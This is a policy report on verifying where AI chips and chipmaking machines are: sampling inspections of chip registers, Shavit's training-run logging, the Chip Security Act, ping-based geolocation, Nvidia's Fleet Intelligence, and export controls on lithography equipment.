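Software can read the serial numbers of all 103,000 chips quickly, but the operator controls the software and could have it return numbers for chips that are no longer there. Inspectors therefore need to check some of the chips by hand, and the number they need to check depends on how many are missing.

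Suppose a register lists N chips, d of them are missing, and inspectors choose n entries at random and go to look. The chance that any particular missing chip is outside the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d are outside it is about (1 − n/N)^d. If β is the risk of failure that the inspectors are prepared to accept, they can set the two equal and solve for n:

**n = N(1 − β^(1/d))**

The table is for a site with 100,000 listed chips and β = 0.05, which means inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

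| Missing chips | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Inspectors must check far more chips to detect a small theft than a large one. The sample they need depends mainly on the share of chips missing, and the size of the register makes little difference. If 20,000 chips were missing from a world register of 20 million, a random sample of about 3,000 would be enough to detect the loss.

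The formula assumes that inspectors choose the sample and that the owner has already committed to a list of chips. It doesn't apply if the owner picks the sample, or has a week to borrow chips after learning which ones the inspectors want to see. The formula also assumes that inspectors can tell a genuine chip from a decoy. If decoys fool them half the time, they have to check about 600 chips instead of 300.

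When chips are installed in servers, the number of servers inspectors need to check depends on how the chips are stolen. With eight chips in each, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If a thief takes 1,000 chips by removing 125 whole servers, inspectors have to check the locations of about 296 servers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the thief instead takes one chip from each of 1,000 servers, opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each is enough. Inspectors don't know which method a thief used, so they should plan for the theft of whole servers.

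A missing chip may be a record-keeping error rather than theft. If 0.1% of a register's entries are wrong through carelessness, a sample of 3,000 will include about three discrepancies. Inspectors then have to trace each one, and take a larger sample if the operator can't explain them.

### Shavit's inspections

Even a register with no errors would not show what the chips were computing. Shavit proposed having the chips keep a partial record of their work. At random moments, about once every ten days in the main example, a chip would copy the part of the neural network in its memory and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The owner would store the copy, and the hash would stay on the chip or go to a server that inspectors trust.

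The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors would rerun short pieces of the training to check whether the results matched the transcript. To protect trade secrets, they would do this on an isolated group of computers that both sides trusted.

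The whole system depends on a complete register, because a developer with 20,000 unlisted chips could train a forbidden model on them and inspectors would never see the hashes.

Shavit calculated how many inspections would be needed in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Inspectors would sample the world's chips as a single pool, because a government could split a forbidden run among several companies. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a hash from the permitted part of a run would not prove a violation.

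The number of inspections rises in proportion to the world's total computing power. Shavit assumed a world stock of 30 million H100-equivalents, which the real stock has probably passed already. At 50 million, the same search would take about 390 inspectors, and the number would rise each year. About 30 inspectors would be enough for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, one of the larger sizes in Shavit's table, because a bigger run leaves traces on more chips or for longer. The method therefore suits a limit on the largest runs, but becomes expensive if governments keep lowering the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

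The logging system isn't ready to use. In 2023 the known ways of checking a transcript were rules of thumb, and researchers had fooled some of them with forged transcripts. Shavit also had no reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. He accepted that until someone found one, owners would have to keep some chips outside the system. The register and the serial-number checks don't depend on solving either problem.

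### What size of gap should matter

Chips have no natural equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, so the threshold has to depend on what governments want to prevent. They might choose 10,000 H100-equivalents if they are worried about a rival secretly training a leading model. That is also about the size at which satellites start to detect a data centre reliably. Even a threshold of a few hundred may be too high if the worry is someone copying last year's model.

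The limit on missing chips has to be a fixed amount of computing power, not a percentage. An allowance of 0.1% on 50 million H100-equivalents would let 50,000 go missing, enough for two simultaneous training runs of 25,000 chips each. The limit also has to apply to all of an owner's sites together. Otherwise ten sites could each lose 900 chips under a limit of 1,000 without prompting a response.

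Inspectors also have to add up gaps over time. The 26 chips missing from the invented data centre are worth about $900,000 at the H100's release price and are too few to train a leading model. But the same gap in every 100,000 chips would leave 13,000 missing from a stock of 50 million. As an illustration, a sensible rule might require an explanation for every missing chip, a visit when an owner's unexplained total passes 100 H100-equivalents, and a report to governments at 1,000. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 300 to catch a gap of 1,000 and nearly 3,000 to catch a gap of 100, so a stricter rule would require more staff.

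### Records that already exist

Much of the information a register would need already exists in separate places. The smuggling case in Singapore showed that Nvidia could identify its chips at Megaspeed's sites. Data-centre operators have reason to track equipment that costs tens of thousands of dollars apiece. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their inventories would therefore make up most of a world register.

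Outsiders have to estimate what these companies know. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. That range spans about 250,000 chips, even though it covers only one product line in one quarter and Nvidia is the designer whose sales Epoch AI knows best. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon are more speculative.

The locations of AI chips have become easier to find. By September 2026, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, at 86 sites. These are large sites, which inspectors would have the least trouble finding even without the database.

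The closest thing to a government register at the factory stage is a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in January 2025 for chip factories and packaging companies. It was a response to customers who lied about their designs. A customer could order a processor with just few enough transistors to avoid suspicion, then have a different company package it into a product that needed a licence, so that neither company would see the whole product.

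Under the rule, factories had to presume that an advanced processor needed a licence for export to any destination. They could overcome the presumption if the designer was on a list of approved companies, or if a packaging company on another list confirmed the transistor count of the finished product. The lists started with 33 designers and 24 packaging companies. Unlisted designers could still qualify as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries and gave the factory information about themselves.

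For these authorized designers, the factory had to send BIS a report within about a month of the end of each quarter. The report listed the designer's name and address, the products, any known model numbers, and the quantity sold. The factory also filled in a vetting form with questions such as whether the final destination was a freight company or whether anyone seemed to be paying too much. From April 2026, a designer could keep its authorized status only by applying for approval, and only for 180 days.

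These reports resemble the start of a chip register, but they exclude nearly all the chips that a register would need. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google's parent company were on the approved list from the start, so factories did not have to report their orders. The reports also list quantities but not serial numbers, and they don't track a chip after it leaves the factory's customer. The rule makes sense for catching another front company like those that allegedly supplied Huawei. To create a register, BIS would have to extend the reports to approved designers and require a serial number for each chip. It kept the option of requiring reports for approved companies, but only if they raised security or foreign policy concerns.

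### Cost, secrecy and trust

The database itself would be cheap. Google's suppliers shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Registering them would have added around 8,700 entries a day, far fewer than an ordinary commercial database can handle. Inspections would cost more. If each of 390 inspectors cost $300,000 a year, including travel and equipment, the annual total would be $117 million, about the release price of 3,400 H100s. Convergence Analysis was more worried about who would pay, because a president could order BIS to set up a register, but the agency was already short of money and only Congress could give it more.

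Shavit's logging would burden owners more than a register alone, which does not slow the chips. Chips would have to pause while they copy their memory, and someone would have to store the copies. Shavit thought developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

Companies would also worry about trade secrets, because a competitor could learn a lot about their plans from a record of which chips they bought and when. The agency could keep the register confidential, as the IAEA does with plant inventories, and limit what each employee can see. Owners who refuse to let inspectors into a building could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggested for security-conscious owners. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it. For the biggest sites, secrecy is also less valuable than it was, because researchers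 can now estimate their capacity from satellite images and permits.

Theft of the database is harder to guard against. Spies and saboteurs would want to know where every large stock of AI chips is. One defence is for each owner to keep its own list and send the agency only a hash of it on a fixed date. Inspectors would then choose 300 lines at random, the owner would reveal them, and the hash would prove that nobody had changed the list since that date. The sampling formula works just as well with this method.

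However, the agency could no longer match a seller's report with a buyer's, or notice two owners listing the same chip. To regain these abilities, it could have owners submit a coded version of each serial number, made with a secret key so that an outsider could not work out the number by trying every possibility. A thief who stole both the codes and the key could link owners to chips, but would not learn where the chips were.

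For individuals, the privacy problem depends almost entirely on the threshold for registration. Shavit's register would leave out gaming cards and could exempt the few people who buy data-centre chips for themselves. Extending the rules to personal computers would mean policing how private citizens use them, which Shavit considers unacceptable. These limits would protect individuals as long as dangerous training needs large numbers of data-centre chips. If that changes, governments will be under pressure to lower the threshold, and the exemption may not last.

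A more political objection is that a register makes later restrictions easier. Convergence Analysis counts this as an advantage, since a government that knows who owns the chips could then limit how much computing power an organisation may have, or require security features in each chip. It expects the register itself to do little harm to innovation, because listing a chip does not stop anyone from using it. Someone who opposes such limits could agree with all of this and still have a good reason to oppose the register. The law that creates the register could restrict how its data is used, but a later Congress could remove those restrictions.

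## The Chip Security Act and checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check where exported chips actually are, whereas a register records where owners report them to be. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a matching one in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Congressional leaders want to attach it to the defence bill, but had not published the final wording by 4 December 2026.

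### What exporters would have to do

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Senate, covers the AI chips and computers in export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with two related categories. This includes H100s and servers that contain them. The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, when someone sends it on to another country, or when it passes to a new user within a foreign country. Chips that stay in the United States are exempt.

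Each covered chip needs a "chip security mechanism". The original bill left this term so open that almost any software, hardware or physical safeguard would have qualified if it verified the chip's location. A proposed rewrite from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave examples:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certifications by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, if Commerce finds that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
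- "pings", or signals between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce decides can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The committee's March 2026 text repeats the wording on audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads it as requiring only one of about four options, which Commerce would choose.

The choice between pings, audits and certifications would matter a great deal. Pings could check every connected chip daily, while an audit might examine a few hundred chips once a year. A certification is only a statement by the company that holds the chips, so it gives outsiders nothing to check. That may still be enough when the company has a lot to lose by lying, as an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia does.

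The original bill would also require a company with an export licence to tell BIS promptly if it gets credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has been diverted to another user, or has been tampered with. If an exporter sold 10,000 chips to a cloud company and later heard credible reports that 2,000 had been resold, it would have to report the resale. But this part of the bill does not require exporters to look for such information.

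The original bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require licence holders to supply the data. This would provide a legal basis for a register of exported chips, although Commerce would not have to create one.

### How the bill changed

The bill became less demanding between May 2025 and March 2026. The deadline for the first mechanisms moved from 180 days after enactment to one year. The original required mechanisms that verify a chip's location, while the March text requires reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". An exporter could arguably comply by showing that a chip is not in China, without showing which building it is in.

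In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the defence bill. Commerce would first assess possible mechanisms, starting the day the act became law and consulting other departments and the public, and would then report to Congress.

Rehman considers the deadlines far too long, but notes that they are upper limits and that Commerce could act sooner. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold during a one-year wait will have more total computing power than all the chips sold before it. But a much shorter deadline might be unrealistic. Avellar chose the checks in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* for their feasibility and cost, and still allowed about a year to put them in place.

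The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government only $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. At $300,000 a year per inspector, that would pay for 40 inspector-years, enough to check about 40,000 chips if one inspector can check 1,000 a year, as Shavit assumed. Companies would therefore have to do most of the checking, whichever method Commerce chose.

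### How a ping locates a chip

Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The time covers the journey in both directions, so:

**Maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200**

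If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose a buyer claims to keep its chips in Kuala Lumpur, and the landmark is in Singapore. The table gives approximate straight-line distances.

| Where the chip really is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
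|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,420 km | 14 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |
| Beijing | 4,480 km | 45 ms |

If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore, so it can't be in Shenzhen or Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because even a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 40 milliseconds to reply over a congested network. The server should therefore ping the chip many times and keep the fastest result. Operators can also measure the usual delays between landmarks to see how much slower the real network is than the theoretical limit.

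More servers narrow the area. Suppose a second landmark in Penang, in northern Malaysia, gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 400 km of Penang as well as within 500 km of Singapore. The two cities are about 590 km apart, so the chip can't be in either. The circles overlap in an area that includes Kuala Lumpur and a stretch of the Indonesian coast, so the two measurements rule out China but leave it uncertain which country the chip is in.

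The method is weaker near a border. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Hanoi after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the city, but it could still be in China, which begins about 140 km away. To rule that out, officials would need landmark servers on several sides of the chip, or an inspector.

The chip also needs a secret key. Without one, a smuggler could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply in its place. The landmark therefore sends a random number for the chip to sign with its key, as an inspector could. The computer in Kuala Lumpur can't produce the signature itself, and forwarding the number to Shenzhen and waiting for the chip to sign it adds at least 25 milliseconds.

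All of this fails if someone extracts the key from the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that attackers with physical access might be able to do so, and propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

GPS is far more precise than measuring ping delays, but its signals are weak inside buildings. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also considers GPS easier to falsify, and argues that pings are precise enough for export controls. It recommends combining pings with a central chip register. One reason is that investigators need a list of the chips that should respond before they can find out whether an unresponsive one is broken, in storage, on an isolated network or in a smuggler's warehouse.

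### The CSET study

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published a comparison of ways to verify where exported chips are. Tavenner, who interviewed Feldgoise about it, lists five kinds of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

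The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. They recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. The bill would accept company certifications, but it is hard to see how these could meet the criteria unless pings or inspections backed them up.

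The researchers compared the two successful methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

The likely reason is that a ping costs almost nothing once the servers and software exist, while a physical check requires staff and travel. Under the earlier assumptions about inspectors, each physical check costs $300. Checking only a sample saves money, but at a site with 100,000 chips, a sample large enough to detect the theft of 100 would still cost nearly $900,000, whereas pings could cover the whole site every day.

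The 10 million scenarios in which the result holds all come from one modelling exercise, so a mistaken assumption could affect every one of them. The researchers also say that pings have serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they can't reliably show whether a chip has moved from an approved buyer's data centre to another one nearby. They also can't reveal who is using the chip, so they would miss a Chinese company that rents it over the internet. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

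CSET argues that pings would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. CSET's *Export Controls* page concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. For example, if 500 chips at one site stopped responding to pings, inspectors could go there and read the serial numbers.

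AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If pings had shown that the chips were in Russia, or if the chips had never answered from India, investigators could have become suspicious well before the six months were up.

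### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available at no charge in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a service for monitoring large groups of chips, checking their health and validating their integrity. A company with thousands of chips has reasons to want this that are unrelated to smuggling, such as finding 200 chips in one building that are running slowly because of a cooling fault.

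On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers itself after delivery.

*Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement was a change from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. But Nvidia did not say when the requirement will start, which chips it covers, or what will happen to a customer that refuses. Voltgrid News also reports that the tool relies on chips signing reports about themselves, which Nvidia supports only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would leave out H100s and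 H200s, although many of them have been smuggled.

Nvidia says over 100,000 data-centre chips already use the tool. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had shipped roughly 10 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so the tool covers about 1% of them, and a smaller share if chips sold in 2026 are included. The new requirement will raise that share, but it won't apply to American cloud companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power, or to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

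Faking a signed report from a chip would be harder for a customer than altering a spreadsheet, but Fleet Intelligence is still closer to a nuclear plant's own accounts than to an IAEA inspection, because Nvidia designs the tool, decides who must use it and earns money from the customers it checks. If Nvidia finds that a large buyer has lost 5,000 chips, it has to choose between reporting the buyer and keeping the business, though the bill's reporting duty would make silence riskier. An independent inspector doesn't depend on sales to the buyer and reports to someone other than the seller. Inspectors can choose which sites to visit and look for chips that aren't on the customer's list.

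BIS audits could provide some of that independence, depending on how often they happen and whether BIS can compare the tool's records with chips on site. Nvidia did not say whether BIS will see the data between audits. To a foreign government, an American agency auditing an American company's records would still not be an outside check.

Some sellers in the region are willing to accept the requirement. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with an office in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that the new US export rules were adding work for honest customers who had already passed screening, but he said the company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval to buy chips.

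### Whether tracking would work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the technical questions in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

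Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that tracking is feasible, because Nvidia already offers it as a way to verify location. The claim that tracking is "untested" is harder to dismiss, because the first 100,000 chips belonged to customers who had chosen to use the tool, while a smuggler would be trying to defeat it. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia had earlier declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

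Nvidia has also argued that location checks are not foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that methods based on software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that such hardware would probably need much more research. It mainly argues that anyone who wants to build a large data centre in China would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips, and keep doing so. This is convincing for large sites, which matter most for training, but location checks would be a weaker deterrent for a seller with 50 chips.

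Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking can't work at scale because chips sit inside servers, often in buildings that outsiders know little about. Pings avoid much of this difficulty because the chip responds directly, so nobody has to find the server first. The article's stronger argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters of the bill can reply that it is meant to catch smuggling and that the November rule on remote access covers rented chips, but that rule relies on data centres to check their own customers.

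### Kill switches and security holes

Nvidia's slogan against hardware controls is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. A hospital or a foreign ministry might reasonably refuse to buy chips that an American official or a hacker could turn off.

The worry had some basis in the original bill, which told Commerce to study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function and to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. The July 2025 draft added a clause about this. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety campaign group CAIS Action Fund, quotes the clause as proof that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

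Under a clause in the July draft, nothing in the act should be read as *directing* Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The act would therefore not oblige Commerce to require such a mechanism, but the clause does not stop Commerce from using other legal powers or a company from adding one voluntarily. Congress could write an explicit ban in one sentence if it wanted one. Critics are nonetheless wrong to claim that the bill demands a kill switch, and a chip's location can be checked by ping without one.

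The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would also give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. Any software that answers messages from outside adds some risk, and the July draft includes provisions meant to limit it. The draft would not direct Commerce to mandate location hardware or to require anything that undermines a chip's cybersecurity, and it would require Commerce to prioritize reducing security and confidentiality risks when adding stronger mechanisms. Fleet Intelligence is also available as an open-source project, so customers can inspect at least part of what they install. The remaining risk would depend on the mechanism Commerce approves.

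### Foreign buyers

The technology industry group ITI objected on commercial grounds before the committee vote, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. ITI accepts that companies may have good business reasons to verify where chips are. It opposes a government mandate because foreign customers would see it as a sign of growing American control over the technology they buy and might turn to other suppliers. CSIS also asks whether the bill's mechanisms would preserve global trust in American technology.

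Supporters answer that verification could make exports easier. The bill's opening section includes a hope that location checks will allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The original version would require Commerce to include any recommendations for such changes in its yearly reports to Congress. Rudometkin's reaction suggests that some buyers would accept location checks in return for easier exports. But the hope isn't binding, and the government that eased H200 exports in January 2026 tightened the rules for Malaysia and Singapore in November, so a buyer could install the tool and still have to wait for a licence.

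The July draft addresses the risk of losing customers to foreign chipmakers. Commerce would have to assess each year how competitive foreign AI chips were, and under some conditions it could waive the requirements if large volumes of foreign chips were undermining the act's goals. For now, buyers who want to avoid American controls have few alternatives. The main one is Huawei, which has a small share of the market. Neither side has estimated how many sales companies would lose under a tracking requirement.

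### Audits that the owner can see coming

Rehman, who has no legal training and does not claim to have done deep research, noticed that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating chips out, or install chips just for the visit, as the smuggler in Malaysia did.

IAEA inspectors can make some visits without notice. Two people can load a server into a van, so chips are easier to move than the contents of a reprocessing plant, and chip inspectors need surprise at least as much.

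The bill would allow surprise visits, since "periodic" means only that audits must recur, and Commerce could require random dates and short notice in its regulations. Pings would help between visits. If a chip responded to pings from Malaysia every day until the auditors left and then stopped, it would be an obvious target for a second inspection. But Commerce might approve audits alone for some buyers, and companies will probably lobby for plenty of warning. If American officials carry out the visits themselves, they will also need the host government's cooperation, which can take longer to arrange than it takes to move the chips.

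## Controls on chipmaking machines

Location checks can only track chips that an exporter has sold, not chips that a country makes for itself, such as those Huawei gets from Chinese factories. Other governments can slow that production only by restricting the machines those factories use, and they have done so in stages since 2019.

### What the machines do

An advanced chip factory has hundreds of machines. American companies and Japan's Tokyo Electron make most of the best ones for deposition (laying down films), etching and inspection. ASML makes nearly all the advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern.

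A lithography machine projects an image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest pattern it can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, which measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect:

**Half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. The factor k depends on how well the factory has tuned its process and can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

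Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a process factor (k) of 0.27, they print a half-pitch of about 39 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, each machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

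| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Half-pitch in one exposure | Approximate price | Sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 39 nm | €75 million | Well over 1,000 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm | €200 million | A little over 300 |
| Newest EUV ("High-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm | €350 million | A few |

A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns through multiple patterning. It prints every second line in one exposure and the remaining lines in another, or uses extra deposition and etching steps to multiply the lines. Every added step takes time and can ruin the wafer. If a process needed 30 extra steps and each left 99% of the chips intact, only 74% would be intact at the end.

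An EUV machine is about the size of a bus, weighs roughly 180 tonnes and travels in about 40 freight containers. It also needs constant attention. Tin from the droplets gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, and the lasers in immersion machines wear out. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

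### Why machines are easier to count

Inspectors could visit every EUV machine in the world rather than a sample, because there are only a few hundred, compared with more than 20 million AI chips, and five companies (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron) own nearly all of the machines. An EUV machine is also too large to move in a van, and reinstalling one takes months and normally requires ASML's engineers.

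Chipmaking machines also stay important for longer than chips. Developers stop training leading models on a chip after about four years, but a lithography machine can produce new chips for decades. Similarly, a reactor uses up a batch of fuel in a few years, while a centrifuge can enrich uranium for as long as it runs.

By a rough calculation, one EUV machine could do the EUV printing for nearly 2 million processors like the H100 a year. This assumes that the machine makes 2,000 exposures a day, each printing one layer across a whole wafer, and that each chip needs 15 EUV layers. At that rate, it could print about 49,000 wafers a year, and the estimate assumes 40 good processors from each. Nvidia sold 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. The machine can't make a chip without the rest of a factory, but a country that had everything else could produce processors on this scale with one undeclared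 EUV machine, so a sensible threshold for missing machines is one.

### Delivered machines, used machines and parts

The argument is strongest for EUV machines, because the Dutch government blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China in 2019 and has allowed none since. It is weaker for immersion machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 now run in Chinese factories, according to estimates in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). An export ban does not affect machines already in China, and an inventory could include them only if China agreed to declare them.

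Owners sell older machines through brokers, sometimes without the maker's involvement. ASML knows where it first delivered each machine and where the ones it still services are, but it may lose track of machines that independent companies maintain. The first inventory would therefore miss some old machines, much as a chip register would miss some old chips.

Parts are even harder to track than whole machines, because a laser, a lens or a wafer stage fits in a crate and a buyer can use it to repair or upgrade an old machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine partly with components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The most important modules would need their own serial numbers in an inventory, but ordinary valves and sensors would still be too numerous to track.

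Chipmaking machines mostly make ordinary chips for phones, cars and televisions, so finding a machine doesn't reveal whether it makes AI chips. Inspectors would also need its records to determine what it printed.

### Export rules from 2019 to 2024

The nuclear trigger list ties a sale of equipment to inspections of the material it will handle. Export rules for chipmaking machines determine whether a sale can happen but don't tie it to inspections, and no outside body counts the machines afterwards.

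| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China, under heavy US pressure |
| October 2022 | United States | Required licences for equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping those factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for ASML's newer immersion machines |
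| October 2023 | United States | Added more equipment, and claimed authority over two older ASML immersion models if they were going to advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over licensing of those two models |
| December 2024 | United States | Added 24 types of equipment and 140 companies, mostly Chinese, to its control lists |

The 2022 rule defined an advanced factory as one that makes processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, working memory with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. This lets a supplier keep selling to ordinary factories, but it relies on the supplier knowing what the factory makes. A buyer can put a machine on an ordinary production line and later use it for advanced chips.

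US law normally applies to a foreign product only if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For the two older immersion models, the October 2023 rule lowered that share to zero, so a single American part was enough. The December 2024 rule widened American authority over foreign-made machines again, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

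The main remaining difference between the allies' controls is servicing. ChinaTalk reports that American companies can no longer maintain machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, including machines they could no longer sell there. It also says that the United States has not substantively updated its equipment controls since December 2024.

### What China makes without EUV

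SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses multiple patterning on immersion machines to make the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips at the 7-nanometre generation, which TSMC reached in 2018. According to IO+, this process costs more than EUV and has a lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield for Huawei's newest AI processor was close to 40%, double that of a year earlier. By the end of 2025, SMIC had also started making a phone processor on a more advanced process, still without EUV.

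Chinese factories can make less than Huawei's sales suggest. For some time after TSMC cut it off, Huawei could still use the 2 million or more TSMC processors that its front companies allegedly obtained, enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips at two processors each. Memory also limits Chinese production, because Chinese companies have much less experience than SK Hynix and Samsung in making high-bandwidth memory.

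Lithography may not be the tightest limit on China's processor production. Suppose an immersion machine makes 4,000 exposures a day and each wafer needs 40 of them. The machine can print about 36,500 wafers a year. If each wafer has room for 80 processors and 40% of them work, that makes almost 1.2 million working processors. These rough assumptions suggest that China could make several million processors a year with a small fraction of its 300 machines. A ban on new machines would then do little to reduce current production unless the existing machines broke down.

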